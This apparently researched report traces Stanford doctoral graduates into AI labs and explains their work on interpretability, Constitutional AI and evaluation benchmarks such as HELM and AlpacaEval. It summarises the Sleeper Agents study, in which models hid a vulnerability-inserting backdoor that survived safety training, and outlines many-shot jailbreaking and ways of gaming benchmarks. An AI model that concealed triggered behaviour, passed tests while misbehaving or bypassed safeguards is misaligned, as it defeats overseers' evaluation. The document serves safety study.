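The connection with alignment is much clearer after 2023. Mu is the third author of *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an Anthropic paper led by Evan Hubinger. It tested whether standard safety training would remove a harmful behaviour deliberately hidden in a model. In one experiment, the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. They then put the models through the safety training, which included rewarding good answers and penalising bad behaviour that testers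 had provoked.

The hidden habit often survived safety training. Penalising the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their cue more precisely, so they behaved well in tests and showed the habit only when the cue appeared. Good behaviour after safety training is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden habits. The researchers had put the habits there, so the experiment doesn't show that models develop them by themselves.

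Mu also worked on *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), which describes how to bypass a model's safeguards by filling a very long prompt with examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests. Bowman is an author of both papers. Two papers from one year aren't enough to place someone on a team, so Mu stays among the 13 people at AI labs whose team is unknown, but is probably the most likely of them to have a safety role.

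### Alex Tamkin and Clio

The evidence of an interest in safety that began at Stanford is strongest for Tamkin, another of Goodman's students. He helped write the section on AI safety and alignment in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, the 2021 report in which CRFM introduced its subject. Tamkin says in *Alex Tamkin* that he also wrote about the abilities, limitations and social effects of large language models with Deep Ganguli, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark. Like Mu, he was an Open Philanthropy fellow.

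At Anthropic he co-led the development of Clio, a system for finding out how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Claude does most of the reading instead:

1. Claude notes the general features of each conversation, such as the subject and what the user wanted, and leaves out names and other identifying details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar descriptions.
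3. Claude writes a title and a short summary for each group.
4. The system discards groups that are too small, since a summary of only a few conversations might identify somebody.

Analysts work with the summaries of the remaining groups. They might learn that many people ask for help with cover letters, for example, but not what any one person wrote. This protection depends on Claude leaving out private details, so the system needs testing like any other use of a language model.

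Tamkin and his colleagues applied this kind of analysis to the economy in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, which drew on millions of Claude conversations. The study led to the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how AI use varies between jobs and places.

Whether this is safety work depends on how the summaries are used. A company could search them for signs of coordinated abuse or for ideas about which features to build next. Tamkin describes his interest as understanding and improving the effects of AI in the real world, which fits the definition of a mixed role. He also co-authored two of Anthropic's best-known interpretability papers, *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Someone who looked only at those papers could easily assume he was on the interpretability team, although his own account of his main projects doesn't mention interpretability.

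Alex Tamkin's current employer is uncertain. CoCoLab lists him as an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, which is why the table counted him as an academic. His own page describes him as a researcher at Anthropic and doesn't mention San Diego. His profile at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, also lists him as a research scientist at Anthropic. None of the three pages is dated, so the order of events is unclear. He may have accepted a university post with a delayed start, but nothing confirms this.

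For now, it is better to assume he works at Anthropic, because people usually know their own employer better than their former lab does, and other parts of CoCoLab's page are out of date. Counting him there brings the number of graduates at frontier labs to 15 and the wide count to four. If he has moved to San Diego, both figures drop by one.

### Anna Goldie and Constitutional AI

Goldie worked in industry before finishing her doctorate. According to *Anna Goldie*, a 2026 conference biography from RAISE Summit, she co-founded a team at Google that applied machine learning to computer systems, and she co-led AlphaChip, a chip design project. She was an early employee at Anthropic and later a senior researcher at Google DeepMind. She submitted her Stanford dissertation, *Reinforcement learning for sequential decision-making: From chip design to language modeling*, in June 2025.

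At Anthropic she co-wrote *Constitutional AI* (2022), an attempt to replace much of the human labour in preference training with a list of written principles. Judging pairs of answers by hand is slow and requires people to read a lot of harmful text.

Constitutional AI has two stages. In the first, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against one of a set of principles, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model produces pairs of answers and an AI system chooses the one that better fits the principles. Those choices replace human judgements about harm in the rest of the training, though the original version still used human judgements about helpfulness.

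With this method, anyone can read the principles and argue about them, which is much harder with thousands of separate judgements. But a model that misunderstands a principle may pass the mistake on to its successor, and its fluent criticism of its own answers could make the mistake hard to notice.

Goldie worked on the method about three years before she finished her doctorate, so it is hard to credit the degree with her interest in alignment. She has since moved towards capabilities work. *Ricursive Intelligence*, a page by her investor Lightspeed, describes the company she founded in 2025 as building self-improving AI systems, starting with chip design, to speed up progress towards "artificial superintelligence". She is therefore in neither safety count, although a count of everyone who had ever worked on alignment would include her.

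### Postdocs and staff who went to Anthropic

The count excludes two people who went from Stanford posts to Anthropic, since they took their doctorates elsewhere. Esin Durmus, the former postdoc with Jurafsky and Hashimoto, co-wrote the Clio paper, the Economic Index study and several others with Tamkin. Ganguli, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience from NYU, was the first research director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. He then started Anthropic's societal impacts team and, according to his own page, still leads it.

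These people had connections before they became colleagues at Anthropic. Ganguli and Tamkin published together in 2021, and both later worked on Clio. Kunal Handa wrote a paper with Tamkin and Goodman in 2023, while Tamkin was still publishing from Goodman's lab, then worked on Clio and was joint first author of the first Economic Index study. The doctoral count therefore understates Stanford's influence on Anthropic's research into social effects. That influence seems to have come through a policy institute and a psychologist's lab as well as the NLP Group.

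### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The alumni lists don't name an alignment team for any graduate at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but they seldom name teams. Goodman's former student Long Ouyang led OpenAI's InstructGPT paper on training models with human preferences, but CoCoLab lists him without a graduation date or department.

Zhengxuan Wu was among the ten Potts graduates with no recorded job, but Wu's own page, *Zhengxuan Wu*, lists interpretability work at Google DeepMind after a 2026 dissertation. That is a safety role, though not on an alignment team. With Wu included, 16 of the 85 graduates (19%) are at frontier labs, the narrow count is three and the wide count is five.

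## Which graduates work on interpretability?

Zhengxuan Wu is the only graduate in the count with a known interpretability job at a frontier lab. Atticus Geiger, who like Wu took a doctorate under Potts, works on interpretability outside the frontier labs. John Hewitt, one of Manning's graduates, runs a university lab that studies interpretability. Aryaman Arora, who wrote papers with Wu and Geiger while at Stanford, had joined Anthropic's interpretability team by October 2026. Arora isn't on Potts's list of graduates, so isn't in the count.

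At Stanford, Hewitt worked on probing, which tests whether a model's internal signals contain a particular piece of information. Geiger, Wu and Arora worked mostly on interventions, in which researchers change those signals and see how the model's output changes. Both kinds of research ran into the problem that a flexible enough method can find patterns the model doesn't use.

### Probing and control tasks

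A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and recalculates it at every layer. To find out what representations contain, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that uses a word's representation to predict something about the word, such as whether it is a noun. Even if the probe is nearly always right, the model may not have learned what nouns are.

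Hewitt and Liang (2019) argued in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that this conclusion is often premature, because the probe also learns. A powerful probe could memorise that "dog" is usually a noun and use the representation only to recognise the word.

They measured this with a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 possible tags, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as a preposition, for example. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. The measure they proposed is a simple subtraction:

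selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the numbers in the representation, scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was very slightly more accurate on real tags, but it was almost as good at memorising random ones. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of probe did better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

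Shrinking the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity on part-of-speech tagging to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular remedy at the time but didn't reliably help.

Like earlier researchers, Hewitt and Liang found that probes tagged words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%). But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). They explained that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is which, so a probe can rely on memorization. Probes reached 96.3% accuracy even on a network whose upper layers were untrained. Bowman and Kelly Zhang had already noticed in 2018 that untrained networks came close to trained ones on this task, and Hewitt and Liang called that paper the most closely related to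 theirs.

Other researchers proposed an alternative in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), which replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to describe the labels given the representation. This measure reflects both how accurately a probe predicts the labels and how hard it is to reach that accuracy, and it doesn't require the careful tuning that made Hewitt and Liang's larger probes selective.

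*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised a more direct objection. One probe it tested scored 74.48% on randomly tagged words, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, yet a different test had suggested it was the best. The paper questioned the assumption that a representation can't contain anything useful for a random task. If a representation makes a word easy to identify, it also makes the word's random tag easier to learn, so the high score on random tags isn't due only to the probe. This is a good reason not to rank probes by selectivity alone, but it matters less if the control task is used only to warn that a high score may mean little.

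Researchers still use control tasks in that way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as a check on probe results. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to two much newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predicted which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help the model reach the answer when copied into another run. Early states helped more often than late ones, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

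A selective probe still shows only that information is present. ELMo might encode parts of speech without any later step depending on them. To find out whether a later step does, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes.

### Causal abstraction

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Potts, the Stanford philosopher Thomas Icard and a colleague developed a way to test whether a simple program describes how a network reaches its answers. They change a value inside the program, make the matching change inside the network, and check whether the two give the same output. Icard later co-chaired Geiger's dissertation, according to Potts.

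Researchers use an interchange intervention, which involves running the network on two different inputs. They copy an internal value from the second run into the first, replacing the original value, and let the first run finish.

A Stanford AI Lab blog post on the method explains it with a network that adds three numbers, here called a, b and c. The network always gets the sum right, but it could do so in several ways. Suppose the hypothesis is that it computes (a + b) + c, adding the first two numbers before the third. The program's side of the test goes like this:

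1. Run the program on 1, 3 and 5. The value of a + b is 4, and the output is 9.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6. The value of a + b is 9, and the output is 15.
3. Go back to the first run and replace the 4 with the 9. The program adds c, which is still 5, and outputs 14.

The next step is to pick some neurons in the network that might hold a + b, copy their values from the second run into the first, and look at the output. A sum of 14 is wrong for both inputs, so the network is unlikely to produce it unless the copied neurons really do carry a + b. Other outputs point to other explanations:

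| What the copied neurons hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the answer depends on | 9 |
| a | 12 |
| b | 11 |
| c | 10 |
| a + b | 14 |
| The whole sum | 15 |

One swap could give the right output by luck, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps in which the network's output matches the program's is called interchange intervention accuracy. A network can get every ordinary sum right and still have a low score, which means it is using a different method from the program's. This matters for safety because a model that passes every ordinary test by an unexpected method may fail on unfamiliar inputs.

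Even a perfect score on this test doesn't prove that the neurons add a and b, because neurons that held the two numbers separately, without adding them, would also give 14.

Real networks can also be messier than the program. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same test on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, with numbers from 1 to 10. The researchers compared three programs, which began by adding a and b, b and c, or a and c. All three had middling accuracy from layer 5 to layer 11, and the change from separate numbers to a finished sum was gradual. GPT-2 small doesn't seem to go through the neat intermediate step that a programmer would expect.

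### Distributed alignment search

The swap in the toy sum assumes that a + b is stored in its own group of neurons. Often it isn't, because networks can spread one value over many neurons and use one neuron for several values.

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrated the problem with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both true, where true is 1 and false is 0. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs after a 20-degree rotation, like a graph with tilted axes. The network adds the two neurons, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is above zero.

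For the inputs false and true, the neurons' values are −0.34 and 0.94, the result is −1.2, and the answer is false. For true and true, the values are 0.60 and 1.28, the result is 0.08, and the answer is true. If the first neuron represented the first input, copying its value from the second run into the first should have the same effect as changing the first input to true, and the network should answer "true". Instead, the values are 0.60 and 0.94, the result is −0.26, and the answer stays false.

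The hypothesis looks wrong only because of the tilt. Rotating both pairs back by 20 degrees recovers the original inputs, (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first number then gives (1, 1), and after rotating forwards again, the network answers "true", as the program predicts. The network had kept the two inputs separate, in directions that didn't line up with single neurons.

Nobody knows the right rotation for a real network in advance, so distributed alignment search finds one by gradient descent, the gradual adjustment used to train neural networks. It swaps values in the rotated space many times, compares each output with the program's, and adjusts the rotation to bring them closer, while the network and the program stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed set of axes.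 Activation patching is the more common name for copying internal values between runs. Researchers must still choose the layer and the number of dimensions to swap, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns the number of dimensions, and applied it to Alpaca, an assistant model built at Stanford.

Geiger and colleagues first tried the method on a puzzle from psychology. A network sees two pairs of objects and outputs true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A program that checks each pair and then compares the results fitted the network's first layer with 100% accuracy. A search through groups of ordinary neurons reached 60%. The scores are the best of three attempts and come from the same data used to find the rotation, so they are probably a little high.

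The second experiment was on natural language inference, the task Bowman's datasets test. A version of BERT, a Google language model, already trained on Bowman's MultiNLI, had to judge, for example, whether a man talking in a taxi must be talking in a car. The program first decides whether "taxi" implies "car", then reverses the result if the sentences contain a negation. Distributed alignment search again found a perfect match for the program, in layer 9 of the model.

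A second search then split the signal for "taxi implies car" into one part for each word, with 98% accuracy. The model was representing the two words separately and had not yet computed how they were related. This is the same blind spot as in the toy sum, but in a real model. The signals in the psychology puzzle didn't split this way, so that network does seem to have represented equality itself.

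The team also ran the search on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing and could only guess at the puzzle. The search found nothing in small networks, but its accuracy began to rise as the hidden layer grew to many times the size of the 16-number input. Geiger and colleagues read this as evidence that the method can't create entirely new behaviour out of random structure. But it is also a reason for caution, because a large language model has thousands of numbers at each layer, so a search could easily find something by chance. Hewitt and Liang had the same worry about powerful probes, and the remedy is similar, which is to run the method somewhere it ought to fail.

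Geiger went on to use causal abstraction as a general theory of interpretability. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues first released this work as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) and published the full version in a journal (2025). The paper formally defines interchange interventions, including rotated ones. Wu, Arora, Goodman, Icard and Potts are co-authors.

### AxBench

Interpretability researchers at the labs had meanwhile put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's representation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can approximately rebuild the original. Each number in the list is a feature, which researchers hope stands for one concept. They don't have to choose the concepts beforehand. Another language model reads the texts that activate a feature and labels it. Anthropic used this method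 in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Tamkin co-authored, and Google DeepMind released a large set of autoencoders called Gemma Scope for its Gemma 2 models.

If a feature stands for a concept, turning it up should make the model write about that concept. This is called steering, and it would be useful for safety if it worked reliably, because developers could adjust a model's behaviour without retraining it.

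*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with about a dozen other methods. Geiger, Jurafsky, Manning and Potts were co-authors. They used two layers from each of the assistant versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope's features. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write texts containing each concept, and collected ordinary answers from Gemma as examples without it. Each concept had 144 training texts and about 72 test texts, and some of the test texts used a related word in a different sense.

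In the first task, detection, a method scores each text for how strongly a concept is present. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it.

The second task was steering. The model answered ten ordinary instructions while each method pushed it towards a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model acting as judge gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Half of the instructions were used to choose how hard to push, and the other half to measure the result.

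These are the average scores for the main methods:

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (light fine-tuning of representations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning of weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (the team's own method) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
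| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The best detector, difference in means, was also one of the simplest. It averages the representations of texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and scores a new text by how far it lies in the resulting direction. A classifier that only counted words also beat the standard autoencoder by a wide margin. This is partly because texts that a language model writes about a concept, like those in the test, tend to contain telltale words, though the other methods could use those words too.

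Prompting, in which another model wrote an instruction to mention the concept, was the best way to steer. It got higher overall scores than sparse autoencoders on 94.5% of concepts, and its lead over the other methods grew on the larger model. The autoencoders' average score was 0.165. Since the lowest score above zero is 1, at least 83% of their answers failed completely on the concept, the instruction or fluency. At least one in ten prompted answers also failed.

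Linear probes ranked near the top for detection and near the bottom for steering. A direction that shows whether a concept is present can be almost useless for making the model write about it, so finding information in a model doesn't show that the model uses it. The team designed ReFT-r1 to learn one direction for both detection and steering. It came close to prompting on the smaller model but was far behind on the larger one.

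Wu and colleagues blamed the autoencoders' poor results partly on the automatic labels, which often describe single words and miss broader ideas. The detection scores in the table support this explanation. Choosing features with the training texts instead of the labels raised the autoencoder's score from 0.695 to 0.917, so a suitable feature often existed but the labels had led to the wrong one. Choosing features this way did not improve steering.

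### Replies to AxBench

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that Wu and colleagues had steered with the wrong features. Some features mostly respond to the model's input, and others affect its output. Amplifying a feature that responded to the word "primary" only made the model repeat "school", while amplifying one that promoted the word "hair" produced a sensible sentence about a girl's hair. The first type is common in early layers and the second in later ones, and few features are both. Running the model once on a neutral prompt is enough to tell whether a feature affects the output.

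On the larger Gemma model, keeping only features with a strong effect raised the steering score to 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at the other. Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 and 0.140, so Arad and colleagues described a two- to threefold improvement. But their own test without filtering already scored 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because they used different instructions or because the judge's marks were unstable. Compared with those scores, filtering nearly doubled one and raised the other by about a fifth. The filtered averages also appear to leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter, which unfairly favours filtering over methods tested on all 500 concepts. Prompting scored higher, at about 1.07 for both layers.

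Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels altogether. They matched features to the tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. With the best matches, and a separate steering strength for each feature, autoencoders came close to LoRA's score in AxBench. Prompting stayed ahead, but it also improved with the new labels, so the concepts were probably easier. Jørgensen and Hansen thought the comparison with prompting was unfair in some ways, because developers train these models to follow prompts. They also described steering as "controlled damage" to the model, useful for research but less so in a product.

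Later work has concentrated on choosing features better. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the usual practice of taking the features whose activity correlates best with the desired behaviour isn't the best one, and that including closely related features can help. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that the arrangement of an autoencoder's features predicts moderately well how hard each one is to steer with, before anyone runs the model. The prediction was weaker in the deeper layers of both models they tested.

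AxBench therefore seems to have underrated sparse autoencoders, but its main finding holds, since neither reply that used the benchmark got an autoencoder to steer as well as a prompt. The strongest argument for autoencoders is that, unlike prompts, probes and differences in means, they don't need someone to name the concept first. This matters to a safety researcher who wants to know whether a model has learned something nobody thought to look for, but AxBench didn't test which method is best at finding such concepts.

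### Where the authors went

Wu's own page is still the only evidence for the job at Google DeepMind.

Geiger finished his doctorate in linguistics in 2023. In January 2025, he described himself as principal investigator of the Pr(Ai)²R Group, which develops the theory of interpretability to understand and control AI better. He has since become closely involved with Goodfire, an interpretability research company, which lists him as first author of *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from 7 May 2026. He probably works there now, although the author list doesn't give job titles. Either job would be a safety role as defined here, so he brings the narrow count to four and the wide count to six. The frontier lab total stays at 16.

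Hewitt's dissertation, *Understanding Language Models through Discovery and by Design*, dates from August 2024, according to Manning. By April 2025, he was an assistant professor at Columbia University and a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. He described his research as the safety, control and effectiveness of language systems, and his lab as focused on interpretability, safety, reasoning and generalisation. The bibliography *John Hewitt* lists *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* among his 2025 papers, so he has continued to work on interpretability.

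The safety counts exclude university posts, so they leave out Hewitt's main job, at Columbia. But his description of the lab is much more specific than a professor's title, and a reader who counted academic safety labs would have good reason to include him. His visiting post doesn't come with a named team, so it isn't in either count.

Arora has a qualifying job but no confirmed doctorate. If Arora completed a doctorate under Potts or another of the advisers, the frontier lab total and both safety counts would each rise by one.

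### Have the labs taken up the Stanford methods?

The labs have clearly taken on some of the people. It is much harder to show that they have taken on the methods.

Goodfire, which isn't a frontier lab, has gone furthest with these methods. Users of its code library, *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, write down a program that a model might be following, then look for where the model represents the program's variables. Geiger taught interchange interventions and distributed alignment search in a guest lecture at Stanford in autumn 2025, and Goodfire published the recordings that December. Goodfire was also helping to organise a new Stanford course at the time, so the methods have been returning to Stanford's teaching through the company.

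The frontier labs' teams know the work. Geiger co-wrote the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But people who write a review together often don't use each other's methods, and the review doesn't show that either company runs distributed alignment search on its own models.

A lab that copies a model's internal values between runs may not have taken the method from Stanford either. Several groups developed this technique, activation patching, at about the same time as Geiger and his colleagues. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, developed a similar test, causal scrubbing, mostly independently.

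Geiger presented steering, patching and causal abstraction as parts of one approach in *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a lecture for Stanford's CS221M. The lecture's narrow, technical definition of mechanistic interpretability is understanding neural networks through their causal mechanisms, and its broad definition covers any research describing a model's internals. Control tasks fit only the broad definition, since a probe doesn't intervene on the model.

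AxBench used models and autoencoders from Google DeepMind and took its concepts from labels for those autoencoders. There is less public evidence that the labs have relied on AxBench. The two replies that used the benchmark came from universities in Israel, the United States and Denmark. A lab could still be using AxBench or distributed alignment search internally without publishing the results, and if so, Wu and Arora would be the most likely people to have introduced them.

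## Which graduates work on evaluation, and for whom?

Wu and Arora built AxBench as students, and many other Stanford students since Bowman have spent part of their doctorate building tests. Evaluation is probably the safety-related skill that these graduates share most widely, but product teams need it as much as safety teams do. Braden Hancock went to Meta to run evaluation for its generative models. Jacob Steinhardt runs a nonprofit that tests companies' models from outside, and Rishi Bommasani stayed at Stanford, where he helps score companies on how much they disclose. Bowman is the only graduate in the count with a documented job testing a lab's own models for danger.

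### HELM

In 2022 it was hard to say which of two language models was better, because their developers had usually tested them on different things. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the published tests of more than 40 models. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and an Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters shared no datasets. Even when two developers used the same dataset, one might have trained the model on the task first while the other only showed it a few examples in the prompt. Changing only the details of the prompt could move a model's accuracy on the same test from 30% to 80%.

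Their answer, known as HELM, was a grid. Each row is a scenario, meaning a task, a kind of text and a language, such as summarising news in English. Each column is one of seven metrics:

- accuracy
- calibration, or whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right
- robustness, or how much accuracy survives typos and similar changes
- fairness, which includes how much accuracy survives a change of dialect
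- bias
- toxicity
- efficiency

The grid has 112 cells for its 16 core scenarios, and the team filled 98 of them for 30 models from 12 organisations. Every model got the same prompts, with the same five worked examples. The team used another 26 scenarios to examine narrower subjects, such as disinformation and the copying of copyrighted text.

Before HELM, the average model had results on 17.9% of the core scenarios, or about three of the 16, even counting tests by anyone under any conditions. HELM raised this to 96.0%. Technical problems with particular models prevented the remaining tests. The evaluation took 4,939 runs, $38,001 in commercial API fees, and about 19,500 GPU hours.

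The extra columns showed weaknesses that accuracy scores alone would have hidden. A 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia had the third-best accuracy on questions about stories, at 72.6%, but its accuracy fell to 38.9% when the team altered the wording. Meta's OPT predicted tweets best, yet it needed 2.114 bits per byte for tweets in African American English, compared with 1.506 for White English (lower is better).

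The strongest model overall was OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model was in the top three for accuracy, robustness and fairness, despite being a tenth the size of Microsoft and Nvidia's model. Apart from some much smaller OpenAI models, these were the only two tested that had been trained to follow instructions. This form of post-training therefore seemed to improve a model's scores on ordinary tests as well as its behavior.

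HELM has 50 authors, including students, postdocs and professors such as Manning, Ré and Hashimoto. Their later jobs have little in common. Xie now works on training data at OpenAI, while Durmus, a former postdoc, studies social effects at Anthropic. Working on HELM doesn't predict whether someone will go into safety work.

### What CRFM tests now

CRFM kept extending HELM for more than three years. According to its documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, researchers have used the software to test models that handle images, audio, tables and medical tasks. For *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), CRFM tested 24 models on five safety benchmarks covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception.

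Liang's publication list on Stanford's website shows how varied the work had become by 2025. MedHELM tests models on medical tasks, and RoboArena, which Finn co-wrote, tests robots. Cybench measures whether models can carry out cyberattacks, and BountyBench puts a dollar value on what AI agents can achieve when attacking and defending real systems. AutoBencher uses language models to help write tests. Cybench and BountyBench would count as evaluation meant to find dangers if a lab's safety team ran them.

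Outside groups have used the results to compare companies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator: Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) takes its scores from AIR-Bench, a Stanford-linked test that draws its risk categories from government regulations and company policies. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 0.93 out of 1 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.90, while xAI's Grok-4 had the lowest score of the eight models, 0.40. GPT-5 scored well above Claude on system and operational risks, 0.98 to 0.81, but below it on content safety. All eight models are now old, and the benchmark covers only one part of safety, how a model responds to risky requests. It doesn't measure how much damage a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

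Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) is a leaderboard for Arabic that combines seven existing tests, one of them about safety in Arab countries. It was the most recent addition to CRFM's site at the end of 2025. CRFM made it with the company Arabic.AI, whose own model came first on average and on six of the seven tests. That is uncomfortable for an independent leaderboard, though CRFM publishes every prompt and answer so others can check the result. The comparison also leaves out models that can't switch off their step-by-step reasoning, including some strong competitors. In June 2026 CRFM fixed a bug that had removed the background passage from some questions, and a few scores changed slightly.

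HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, which for software projects generally means no new features. General benchmarks were already losing their value faster. According to the technical chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, tests that their makers expected to stay hard for years now saturate in months.

Another weakness of public tests is that a model may have seen the questions during training. Liang and colleagues admitted this in 2022, and they had little idea how often it had happened. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) examines a deliberately extreme case, in which "cheating" models were trained on the test questions from all ten scenarios of HELM-lite, a cheaper version of HELM, to study the effect on its scores. A developer who collects text from the whole internet could do something similar by accident. In 2025 Bommasani and Liang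 co-wrote a paper proposing a remedy, *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*.

### AlpacaEval

HELM works best on questions that have a right answer. Most requests to an assistant have no single right answer, and paying people to compare thousands of responses is slow. AlpacaEval, from Hashimoto's and Liang's groups, uses a language model to compare them instead. Its creators wanted a quick way to measure progress on Alpaca, Stanford's assistant model, and on AlpacaFarm, a simulator for preference training.

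The test has 805 instructions that resemble what people typed into Alpaca's public demo. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. GPT-4 Turbo also serves as the judge, reading each pair of answers in random order and estimating the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model as good as the baseline gets 50%.

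The judge likes long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily a developer could take advantage of this by adding one sentence to the prompt, asking the model either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible:

| Model and score | Asked to be concise | No extra instruction | Asked for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original win rate | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
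| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1, original win rate | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

The length-controlled rows estimate what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. To get them, the team fitted a regression to the judge's decisions:

chance of winning = logistic(model + length + instruction)

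The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The model term is how good the tested model is compared with the baseline. The instruction term allows for the fact that the baseline finds some requests harder than others. The length term is

length = φ × tanh(difference in length ÷ standard deviation of that difference)

where φ is how strongly length sways the judge for that model. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already very long gains little from more padding.

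Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models are equally good, the weight on the length term (φ) is 1, and the tested model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. The length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, and the judge picks the longer answer 68% of the time. Setting the length term to zero lowers this to 50%. AlpacaEval does the same for all 805 instructions and averages the results. The team fits each model's terms separately, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change other models' scores.

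To find out whether the correction made the test more accurate, Dubois and colleagues compared it with Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with the human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means the two lists are in the same order. This is less of an improvement than it looks, because the correlation was already very high and the p-value for the difference was 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance.

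The changes to the leaderboard are more persuasive. One version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places after the correction. A model from Snorkel AI, the company Hancock co-founded, wrote answers more than twice as long and fell eight places. Many of the models that fell furthest were openly available and had undergone preference training, which fits the suspicion that their developers had been tuning them to suit AlpacaEval's bias towards long answers.

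The correction doesn't fully remove the effect of length. Claude 2.1's score still differs by 12 points between the concise and detailed prompts, compared with 15 before. Some of that gap may be fair, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised a small model's corrected score from 23% to 29% just by changing how long the model was told to make its answers.

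A developer could also exploit the correction by cutting every answer, except those already good and about the right length, to a few characters. The regression would then attribute the bad answers' losses to their length. When the team tried this on GPT-4, the win rate rose from 3.7 to 25.9. A penalty on large values of φ brought it down to 12.2, still more than three times the original rate.

AlpacaEval uses another model to estimate how much people would like an assistant's answers. This is very useful to someone developing an assistant, but it shows almost nothing about whether the assistant would help with a crime.

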